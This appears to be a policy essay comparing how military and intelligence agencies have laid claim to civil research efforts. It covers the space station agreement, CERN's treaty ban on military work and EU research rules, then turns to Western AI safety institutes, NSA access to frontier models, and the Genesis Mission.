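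The partners had told their voters that the station was a civil project, and Spradling writes that the demand threatened to dissolve voters' support. The partners also had legal reasons to object. The European Space Agency's founding convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", and Japan's parliament had resolved in 1969 that the country's space work should be peaceful, which Japanese governments took to mean non-military.

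The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 257* (February 3, 1987) ordered American negotiators to make the partners agree that the United States could use its own part of the station, and the servicing equipment Canada was building, for national security "without their consent". It also required that the United States be able to run its core station even if every partner left. This weakened the partners' best threat, which was to withdraw.

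### What the 1988 agreement allowed

The United States, Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed the space station agreement on September 29, 1988, the day the Shuttle returned to flight. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station* put the project's cost at $23 billion. The Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, published the full text as *Agreement among the Government of the United States of America* (1989). Article 1 describes a "civil Space Station for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law", and Article 14 requires it to remain a civil station as the partners add to it.

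The agreement does not define "peaceful". Some lawyers read the word as ruling out all military activity in space, and others as ruling out only aggression. The United States takes the second view. Under the policy in SpaceNews' *National Space Policy*, peaceful purposes allow activities "in pursuit of national security" goals. Spradling regretted the omission, because nearly all the Western countries active in space took part in the negotiations and could have set a precedent.

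Under Article 9, the partner that supplies an element of the station decides whether a proposed use of that element is peaceful. But no partner may invoke this power to stop another from using resources that come from the station's infrastructure, such as electricity.

Suppose the US Navy wants to test a missile-tracking sensor. If the Navy puts it in the American laboratory, the United States alone decides whether the test is peaceful. The United States also has a share of the space in the Japanese laboratory, but Japan decides whether the test is peaceful there and can refuse it. Even if Japan refuses, it can't cut off power to the same sensor in the American laboratory.

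Canada probably had the least control. The agreement counts its contribution, a robotic system for moving and repairing equipment, as part of the infrastructure, so Canada would have had trouble withholding it from a military job. Spradling lists the definition of "infrastructure" and NASA's control over management among the provisions that tend to help military use.

The governments also exchanged letters about Article 9 when they signed. By the usual account, the United States reserved the right in its letter to use its own elements and its share of resources for national security purposes as it defined them. The partners stated in their letters that they would judge uses of their own elements. Washington therefore got nearly everything it had sought in the 1987 directive, while the partners could decide whether to allow military work in their own laboratories.

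The compromise depended on the station having separate rooms with separate owners. Forethought's proposal for an international AI project has no equivalent to those rooms, because a model's weights are a single file that is useless in pieces. The closest arrangement would give each founder a working copy and let that founder decide which uses were peaceful. That would remove the protection Forethought hoped to gain by splitting the encrypted weights among the founders.

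### How much the military used its right

Assembly of the station began in November 1998, ten years after the signing. The Strategic Defense Initiative had ended in 1993. Russia had joined the project, and the presence of Russian crew members made the station a poor place for secret American work. The new agreement of January 1998, as published by the Government of Canada, kept the words "civil" and "peaceful purposes".

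The military's known use of the station has been modest research. The Defense Department's Space Test Program, which finds rides to orbit for military experiments, has sent instruments and material samples there. One instrument, a Naval Research Laboratory camera for studying coastal waters, was mounted on the outside of the Japanese laboratory in 2009. Japan could have kept it off and evidently did not consider it a problem. Nothing in the public record suggests that the Pentagon used the station to test weapons or to spy, though classified experiments might be missing from that record.

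### Whether an agency invites the claim

NASA itself sought military involvement in the Shuttle. The Air Force was content with its own rockets, and NASA offered to redesign the vehicle in exchange for its support. That support seems to have helped. In July 1970 the Shuttle and station narrowly survived a Senate attempt to delete their funding, and in December the same proposal lost by 50 votes to 26. NASA's decision to postpone the station explains some of that change, so the vote doesn't show how much the Air Force's help mattered. The program's later rescues in 1977 and 1980 are stronger evidence, because both times the defense secretary argued for it directly with the President.

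Without military support, NASA might have had no Shuttle. Logsdon (1998) notes in *Together in Orbit* that the Nixon administration approved only the Shuttle from NASA's ambitious plans for human spaceflight after Apollo. An official at an AI safety lab facing cancellation could likewise reasonably accept military work, on the grounds that a lab with a military customer does more for safety than one that has closed.

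An agency can get a large project approved without the kind of bargain NASA made with the Air Force over the Shuttle. NASA justified the space station on civil and commercial needs and raised some of the money from allies. The Pentagon still demanded access, almost three years after Reagan announced the station. But in return for their money, the allies got a veto over part of the station, which NASA could not have obtained for itself and no American president could remove by order. A safety lab that has to find a sponsor might therefore prefer a foreign government to its own defense ministry, although that government would want access too.

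### Whether the claim lapses

The Air Force's interest in the Shuttle faded once it had better options. The plan for one-orbit photographic flights was out of date before the first Shuttle flew, because in December 1976 the United States launched Kennan, a satellite that used electronic sensors instead of film and sent its pictures to the ground by radio. No Shuttle flew a one-orbit mission, but all of them carried the delta wing and its extra insulation until the fleet retired in 2011.

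NASA also tried to preserve the military's claim on the Shuttle. By 1983 it had planned its flights around military cargo, and it resisted when the Pentagon asked for its own rockets. When Reagan approved the request, he freed the military from a dependence on the Shuttle that NASA had encouraged and a 1978 presidential directive had made official policy. An AI lab that builds up its staff and computing power for one customer may likewise end up defending the arrangement its founders feared.

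The military lost interest in the space station because the missile defense program ended and uncrewed satellites already did most military work in space. But the United States still has the legal right to decide for itself which military uses of its own laboratories on the station are peaceful.

For a safety lab, the timing would matter most. Suppose the Pentagon supports the lab's budget in 2027 on condition that the lab train its model for radar analysis and leave out certain refusals. The training takes two years, and in the meantime a company sells the Pentagon a better model and the Pentagon loses interest. The lab then has a model built for a customer who has left, and may have to pay for another training run to get the one it wanted for research.

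## CERN: a laboratory barred from military work by treaty

The partners in the space station could refuse military work in their own laboratories but not in the American one. Thirty-five years earlier, twelve European governments had agreed to bar military work throughout CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN collides protons at nearly the speed of light to study what matter consists of, and physicists found the Higgs boson there in 2012.

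### What the convention forbids

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states in a single sentence that the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Other articles make the ban on military work easier to keep. CERN may do only research on high-energy particles and closely related work. Its director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to try to influence them. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so a defense ministry can't become the main customer. The director-general may accept gifts only if their conditions fit CERN's purposes. Members can also withhold information they consider sensitive for their security, so CERN can operate without holding state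 secrets.

A member state that wanted CERN to test whether the electronics in its air force's satellites could survive radiation would first need the military clause removed. The Council, where each member state has one vote, would have to recommend the amendment, and every member would then have to accept it in writing, so a single refusal would block it. In the American cases, one legislature or one president could lift or override the barrier.

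Reinterpreting the clause would be easier than amending it, which requires unanimity. The convention doesn't define "military requirements", and the Council settles ordinary policy by simple majority. A majority might decide that testing a chip that is also used on weather satellites is not work for military requirements. If the tests amounted to a new program, they would need approval from two thirds of all the members.

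### What the clause does not bind

The members rewrote much of the convention in a revision that took effect in 1971 but kept the military clause unchanged from the original text, which Britain's foreign ministry published (FCDO, 1960). There is no publicly known case of CERN breaking that clause.

The clause restricts what CERN does, but not how others use its results. The physicist John Ellis describes the practice in a section of the paper *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). Partner countries agree that their work with CERN is non-military, but some partner institutes also do military research. CERN's results are open to everyone, including weapons designers. In 1993 CERN released the software for the World Wide Web, which a staff member had invented, for anyone to use free of charge. Armies have used the web since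 then, and this does not breach the clause.

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, in Russia, declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", according to Altmann and colleagues. This goes further than CERN's clause, but it is hard to see how an institute could enforce it against someone who has read a published paper.

The clause also doesn't keep politics out of CERN. At the end of 2023 the Council decided to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024. Altmann and colleagues, who oppose such sanctions, say CERN had excluded a country only once before, when it carried out a UN Security Council decision against Serbia and Montenegro. Members of an AI laboratory with the same clause could shut out rival countries without doing any military work.

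### The European Union's civilian-only rule

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program for 2021 to 2027, began with a similar rule. The regulation that created it gives its research "an exclusive focus on civil applications". A separate European Defence Fund funds military research.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, began to question the separation in a January 2024 white paper on dual-use research, which has both civilian and military uses. In 2025 it proposed opening part of Horizon Europe to such research. A European Parliament committee supported the idea that September (*MEPs back measures to boost EU support for security and defence investments*). The member states' research ministers also supported it, with conditions (Agence Europe, *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*).

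The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, adopted on December 19, 2025, kept the civilian-only rule but added a "targeted exception" for the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that finances start-ups. The preamble cites Russia's war against Ukraine and the difficulty small defense companies have raising money. It also states that existing defense programs could not buy direct stakes in companies that were scaling up.

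| Part of Horizon Europe | Before December 2025 | Since December 2025 | Member states' position for 2028–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most research | Civilian only | Civilian only | Open to dual-use projects, with some funding rounds reserved for them |
| EIC Accelerator, for start-ups | Civilian only | Open to dual-use projects that advance a civilian use | Open to defense start-ups too, with a cap on defense-only rounds |
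| EIC scale-up investments, for growing companies | Civilian only | Open to critical defense technologies | Scale-up financing moves to a separate fund |

The Commission began using the exception in June 2026. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reported a €100 million funding round for defense companies, about a thousandth of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget. The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* reported that companies with dual-use products could apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, and that AI was among the eligible fields.

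The member states' text for the next program, published as the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), goes much further and makes "dual-use by design" a principle of the whole program. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) objects that this endangers the program's civil character. It prefers to confine dual-use research to a few clearly identified funding rounds and strongly opposes defense-only projects.

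None of this is law yet, and the civilian-only rule still governs most of Horizon Europe. The Parliament's research committee adopted its position on November 10, 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that a vote of the full Parliament and negotiations with the member states were still to come. Two weeks later, *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), from the European Science-Media Hub, the Parliament's science information service, described a forthcoming study suggesting that the EU consider giving dual-use technology priority in its next long-term budget.

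### Why CERN's rule lasted

Voting rules explain part of the difference. An EU regulation like this one needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population, so no single government can block it. Each research program also expires after seven years, and supporters of the civilian-only rule have to win the vote again each time. Supporters of CERN's clause can keep it by refusing to consent to a change.

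Restrictions that depend on one government or institution have changed even more easily. Altmann and colleagues give several examples. Flanders effectively barred public money for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s until a minister relaxed the policy in 2018. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and bans clauses limiting them to civilian research.

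The closest comparison with CERN is DESY, a German accelerator laboratory whose guiding principles commit it to peaceful research. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion about whether to allow military work, and opponents started a petition. CERN's management could hold a similar discussion, but it could not allow military work without the agreement of every member state. The comparison is imperfect because DESY runs a powerful X-ray source for studying materials, which has more obvious military uses than research on the Higgs boson.

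Demand for military work matters at least as much as votes. Horizon Europe funds robotics, advanced materials and AI, and some of the companies that make these things want military customers. CERN's proton collisions have little direct military use, and governments that wanted weapons research could do it elsewhere. France's atomic energy agency, for example, has a separate division for nuclear weapons. CERN's sponsors therefore gave up very little by keeping it civilian, as was also the case with the Berkeley laboratory after weapons work moved to Livermore.

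Publication further reduces military demand for CERN's work, because a defense ministry gains no advantage over its rivals from results that everyone can read. It also makes secret work harder to hide, because the laboratory's many visiting physicists expect to see the data.

The lack of military demand was probably the most important of these reasons, and it would not apply to a frontier AI lab. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes commercial AI companies already working with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data. Governments might still sign a treaty with CERN's clause, but they would be giving up much more than they did in 1953.

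### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the phrase to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Marcus wanted an international, multidisciplinary project on CERN's scale, with ample money for basic research and results shared globally. The survey's summary of his plan includes CERN's openness but no ban on military work.

Later proposals put safety first and openness second. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would recruit leading experts, give them a great deal of computing power, and get access to models through agreements with the companies that built them. Its mission would be to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. This would exclude less military work than CERN's treaty does, because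 armies want reliable AI too. But an agency that wanted the model itself would have to go to the company, since the project would only have access to it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that this kind of collaboration could spread dual-use technology and calls for careful limits on membership and strong information security. Those measures would keep the technology from outsiders but wouldn't restrict its use by members' own armed forces.

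*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a joint project whose models would be dangerous enough to need extremely strong protection from theft and safeguards against misuse. Rival countries could join and increase their investments in stages, and each could withhold money if it had concerns about safety or security. A member could presumably also withhold money if it objected to military use. This is weaker than a veto, because the other members could continue without that money, but it might work if no country could afford the project alone. The paper also warns that a CERN for AI could be one of the most radical expansions of international organizations' power in history.

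Forethought's draft treaty has no military exclusion as broad as CERN's, and nobody would expect one in the F-35-style program that Belfield prefers.

The European Union has come closest to building an AI project under CERN's name. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to repeat CERN's success with "AI gigafactories", computing centers big enough to train the largest models. The December 2025 regulation made building them an objective of the EU's digital program. According to its preamble, the gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding AI in defense technologies. Scientists and companies would also use the centers for civilian work, but a laboratory that trained its models there would share machines with defense projects from the start.

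### A lab that cannot publish its weights

A safety lab with its own frontier model could copy CERN's military clause word for word, but the duty to publish would cause a problem if it covered the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a November 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a model for military use on Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's terms forbade military use. Even if a safety lab did no military work itself, publishing its weights would let any army use its model.

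Keeping the weights secret makes the model more attractive to claim, because an agency that got the only copy outside the lab would have something its rivals lacked. It also makes a breach harder for outsiders to notice.

A safety lab would probably also need an intelligence agency's help to keep its model's weights secret. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, and Belfield expected that companies might eventually need their intelligence agencies' support to reach the highest levels and withstand attacks by other states. The agency advising a safety lab on security might be the one that most wanted to use the weights.

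*Mind the Gap* goes further, arguing that restricting the release of weights is futile because attackers can already extract a model's parameters and training data. That seems too strong for the largest models, since known attacks on them have recovered only small parts of the weights. But the lab could not count on secrecy to protect the model completely, especially if outsiders could query it and train their own model on its answers.

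Publishing later is one compromise. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests releasing a model's weights once the risks look low enough, perhaps after better models have overtaken it. But a model that can find flaws in a power station's software will still be able to find them after it has been overtaken, so releasing it is safe only if engineers have fixed those flaws in the meantime. An agency that wanted the model now would also have no reason to wait.

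Instead, the lab's charter could keep CERN's military clause and require the lab to publish, within 90 days, a record of every job it runs for an outsider. An intelligence agency that wanted to break into foreign telephone equipment would probably go elsewhere, because its request would soon be public. The lab could still warn an air force about a flaw in the air force's software, because 90 days would usually be enough time to fix it. Inspectors from several member governments could check the published record against the computers' logs.

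Such a record would cover only jobs run on the lab's own machines, so the charter would also need to require every member's consent before a copy of the weights left the lab. Even then, a treaty would protect an AI lab less well than it protects CERN. A country that leaves CERN can't take the 27-kilometer accelerator ring with it, but a country that left an AI project could keep any copy of the weights it already held and might no longer be bound by the treaty's limits on using them.

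## AI safety institutes and the intelligence agencies

CERN's founders banned military work before the laboratory had anything of military interest. Britain and the United States included no such ban when they announced their AI safety institutes in 2023, and both institutes involved security officials early on. Neither institute is known to have trained a frontier model, but both get early access to the leading companies' models, sometimes in versions that refuse far fewer requests than the public ones.

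### Britain's institute changes its name

The British institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board alongside a deputy national security adviser and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

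Kyle also narrowed the institute's work to risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said the institute would also partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

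Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and the makeup of the 2023 advisory board supports his claim. The institute stayed in the civilian science ministry and kept testing companies' models and publishing research. Its later work with EleutherAI on keeping dangerous biology out of training data would also have fitted the old name. So the change mostly dropped one subject and strengthened existing ties.

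Those ties may have given an intelligence agency access to a restricted model. In April 2026, Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organizations because it was so good at hacking. Axios did not explain whether the British agency could run the model itself or only took part in the institute's tests.

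### The American institute under three names

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside NIST under President Biden, and in August 2024 it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That November it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to NIST, its members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NSA. NSA was involved for more than six months before "safety" was removed from the institute's name.

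In February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that reported plans to cut staff would severely damage the government's ability to study AI safety (Fortune, 2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus more on the commercial potential of AI and support light regulation, but would still test systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

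Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but most of the new body's testing is about national security. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks in the center's current remit. The center also looks for back doors in adversaries' AI, works on evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology.

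The new name comes from a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

| | US AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | The center, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| TRAINS members | Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NIH, NSA | More than 10 agencies as of May |
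| Published results | Reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Very little since June |
| Who directs the staff | NIST | NIST formally, the White House informally |

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that one director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Since then, the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director. The center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

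In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the center.

The same month, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Some evidence suggests this is not the intelligence takeover it appears to be. Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described the group as using existing law to make AI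 companies behave responsibly. According to Reuters, the three testing officials do not report to Clayton.

None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute defines the center's responsibilities, so a commerce secretary could rewrite its mission by announcement and the White House could take over its staff on request.

### What companies provide for testing

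In May 2026 the center announced agreements with three more companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before release and other research. MeriTalk reported that the center had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. All the agreements are voluntary.

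Companies sometimes give testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester wants to find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent and the public version refuses to answer, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not how much help the model could give someone who got around it. To measure that, the tester needs a version that answers.

The tests create a version of the model that the companies don't sell to the public, and an agency planning a cyberattack would want that version. The terms of access to it therefore matter more than they would for an ordinary commercial model.

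The TRAINS taskforce lets testers draw on the Energy Department's knowledge of warheads, which NIST lacks. Slides from NIST (2026) call the center a "central hub" for testing across the government and list the Defense Department and NSA among the taskforce's members. The slides do not explain whether members may query the models directly or see only the results.

### The June 2026 order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. Under the order:

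1. The Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, maintain classified tests of hacking ability. The company can ask the government to find out how its model does.
2. NSA's director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others.
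3. The company may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The company and the government work together to choose those partners, which would get early access to strengthen their defenses.

NSA decides how to set this up and consults NIST's director. Congress gave the two agencies the opposite roles for civilian computers in 1987. NIST's consulting role was also a late addition. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that a May draft of the order left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. The draft also allowed the government 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

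NSA may end up with even more influence than the order gives it, because it probably has most of the expertise among the three agencies. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury seems unlikely to have many people who can test a hacking model.

The order bars the government from using this section to create a licensing system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by August. A company can legally decline to take part, but it may hesitate to refuse a government that buys its products and can restrict their export.

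### NSA asks for every model

On August 27, 2026, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," and said the agency would take advantage of that access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reported that NSA was in extensive talks with leading developers. Kosiba did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

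Defense One lists three possible meanings of "access". The NSA could use a model through the company's own service, where the company could see at least how much the agency used it and could end that use. The agency could run a version inside a government network, which might come close to the third degree of claim, a copy of the weights, depending on who controlled the machines. Or it could receive a model to test the security of classified networks.

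Kosiba was evidently talking about more than testing. Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*, describes the aim as getting the best AI into the agency faster. A presidential memorandum of June 5 had told defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay, and to buy from several suppliers so that the government would not depend on one.

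Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, supports the memorandum. The case for it is that an agency that defends military networks needs to know what attackers' models can do and needs tools at least as good. But under the memorandum, NSA's director decides which models need government scrutiny while NSA staff try to obtain those models for the agency's own work. A company negotiating with NSA over either matter would have reason to worry about the effect on the other.

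Kosiba said that people would always check that NSA's use of AI complied with the law. He meant surveillance law and the agency's internal rules, which limit whom NSA may spy on but wouldn't necessarily stop it from using a model that a company had supplied only for testing.

### Who sees the results, and what else the access allows

The classified tests are meant to produce assessments that the government shares with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence of the order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which most naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) interprets the phrase more broadly, as also letting the director decide when to share results.

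The public now sees much less of CAISI's work, because in June 2026 the administration told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the center would probably keep testing internally, and that some officials thought the June order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. On June 26 Budd asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI continue its work alongside NSA and publish where possible.

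The halt was not complete. NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the *Journal*'s report. The government may find it easier to publish a foreign model's weaknesses than an American model's hacking ability, since publishing the latter could help attackers. But the halt means outsiders can no longer see what the center learns about the models most Americans use.

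The order does not settle whether the government may use its early access for anything besides testing. It says the access should come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. A requirement on use could limit the government to testing, or it could also permit defensive work on government networks.

In September, the National Cyber Director's office agreed to settle a freedom of information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. But in November it declined to produce key documents about the Trump administration's AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

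Another part of the order directs Homeland Security to help agencies, local governments and operators of services such as hospitals and banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This use is benign and presumably needs the company's agreement, but it shows that the administration regards these models as tools to use as well as objects to test.

A company that thought the government had overstepped could not sue under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court. It might be able to sue under its own agreement if that agreement limits use.

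### Has test access become operational use?

No public record shows an American agency using a model in an operation after a company supplied it for testing. The NSA uses commercial frontier models, but in the known cases it does so under direct arrangements with the companies.

Anthropic's Mythos is the best-documented case. Axios reported in April 2026 that NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon, which oversees NSA, was in a dispute with Anthropic. One source said NSA was among the organizations that Anthropic had given access. In June, a Small Wars Journal summary of *Financial Times* reporting (2026) described about six Anthropic engineers working at NSA to help it use Mythos for intelligence work. The summary could not confirm whether NSA had used the model in attacks.

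NSA seems to have little need to divert a model from testing, because Anthropic will supply it and send engineers too. The agency might have a stronger motive if a company refused, or if it wanted the version with fewer safeguards. It can also lose direct access, as parts of the agency temporarily did with Mythos 5, a later version, when the administration restricted it in an export dispute with Anthropic.

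The lack of a public record of diversion is only moderate evidence that it has not happened. The tests are classified, the framework's key documents are secret, and NSA would have no reason to announce it. But several unnamed officials have talked to reporters about NSA's use of Mythos, and none has described a case of diversion.

Testing and use are also hard to separate in some cases. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reported that NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If it ran that evaluation on real networks rather than simulated ones, it would have learned ways into them as well as how capable the model was.

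Test results can be useful even if the model never leaves the testers' hands. Suppose the center measures a model's hacking ability by giving it the software from a popular router, and the model finds a flaw nobody knew about. The June order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with NSA and others, to get such flaws fixed. But it doesn't require testers to send the clearinghouse everything they find, and an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret. This would be the first degree of claim, in which the lab answers an agency's questions, though here the agency might get the information without asking.

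The British case is the hardest to classify. GCHQ spies on foreign communications and, through the National Cyber Security Centre, protects British ones. If it used Mythos through AISI to secure British networks, then a safety body's access has already served an operational purpose, though a defensive one. The single sentence in Axios is not enough evidence to show this.

### The dispute over whether this is still safety work

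Much of the criticism of the renamed bodies has little to do with the military. Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition with other countries. In the ABC News story, critics of the center's move toward the White House feared that politics might lead it to soften its findings to please technology companies. Supporters thought the move might bring the center more influence and money.

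*Mind the Gap* makes the more direct case against a security focus, arguing that concern about AI helping people build biological or nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from existing military uses, such as choosing targets and processing surveillance data. The American center's remit fits this criticism fairly well. It covers what criminals and foreign governments might do with AI, and the possible dangers of foreign systems, but does not mention harm that American forces might do with American models.

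The usual reply is that preventing a biological attack is safety work by any reasonable definition. The people who know what makes such an attack possible often work for defense or intelligence agencies, and a safety body that refused to talk to them would run worse tests. Budd made a similar argument about NSA's knowledge of computer security. The history of TRAINS partly supports this reply, because the Biden administration, which did not object to the word "safety", also invited NSA to join.

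This reply justifies consulting intelligence agencies more than putting one in charge. The center could ask NSA to help design a hacking test and still decide for itself what the results meant and when to publish them. The June order moved that decision to NSA for the models most capable of hacking.

Defenders can also say that testing a model is different from using it. The ABC News story describes how government researchers crash cars into walls to test their safety, then publish the data. Nobody thinks this gives the government a claim on the cars. The comparison is reasonable, but the public can check the crash tests because the data is published, and it can no longer check most of the center's work in this way. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked the government to strengthen the center, so some of the pressure to keep a civilian tester comes from the companies.

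The companies' ownership of the models also helps keep testing separate from use. Anthropic can withhold a version with reduced safeguards, set terms for its use or withdraw it, and could complain publicly if the government ignored those terms. If a government lab trained its own model, there would be no outside owner to object. If NSA asked to keep a test version, the request might be classified, which would prevent the lab's director from complaining in public.

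## The Genesis Mission: state-built AI for science and weapons

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the American program that comes closest to a government lab building its own AI. It connects the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific records in one AI platform. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and AI safety is at most a side interest. But Hammond would give a safety project to the same department, and Genesis shows how that department divides an AI program between science and weapons when no law requires it to keep them separate.

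### What the order created

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and lists "production plants" and "national security sites" among its resources. The platform, officially named the American Science and Security Platform, should eventually offer researchers computers for training models, government datasets, robotic laboratories, and AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out a series of steps.

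The Energy Secretary runs the platform, and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the mission across the government. The mission's director is Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science. All three are civilians, but the order doesn't limit them to civilian work. It requires the department to vet users and to make outside partners follow classification and export laws. Those rules protect the platform from spying and theft, but they don't limit what NNSA, the department's weapons agency, may do with it.

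The mission's priorities can also change every year. The order gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 "challenges" for the platform, and requires the Secretary to update the list annually with the science adviser. Other agencies may propose additions. Congress controls the funding but doesn't vote on the list. A yearly report to the President must cover the platform's capabilities, users, results and partnerships, but doesn't have to state how much of the work is military.

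### Company models and specialized ones

According to *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 Department of Energy fact sheet, the mission's agents run on frontier models from American industry, and the department and NNSA tune some of these models for their own purposes. The department lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Palantir as partners, along with the Tennessee Valley Authority, which makes tritium for warheads. Anthropic is not on the list.

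The models the laboratories train themselves are narrower. A "domain foundation model" is trained on one field's data, such as measurements of materials, and researchers adapt it to particular tasks. A "surrogate" approximates a slow simulation. If a program needs a day on a supercomputer to predict how a metal part will crack, engineers can train a small network on thousands of its past results and get a close estimate in seconds.

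The Department of Energy's July 2026 list of challenges, *Genesis Mission*, describes models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of clinical text. The Department of Veterans Affairs supplied the records, and the training ran on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. That is a lot of training data, but a model trained mostly on medical notes is a poor substitute for a commercial model that can also write software.

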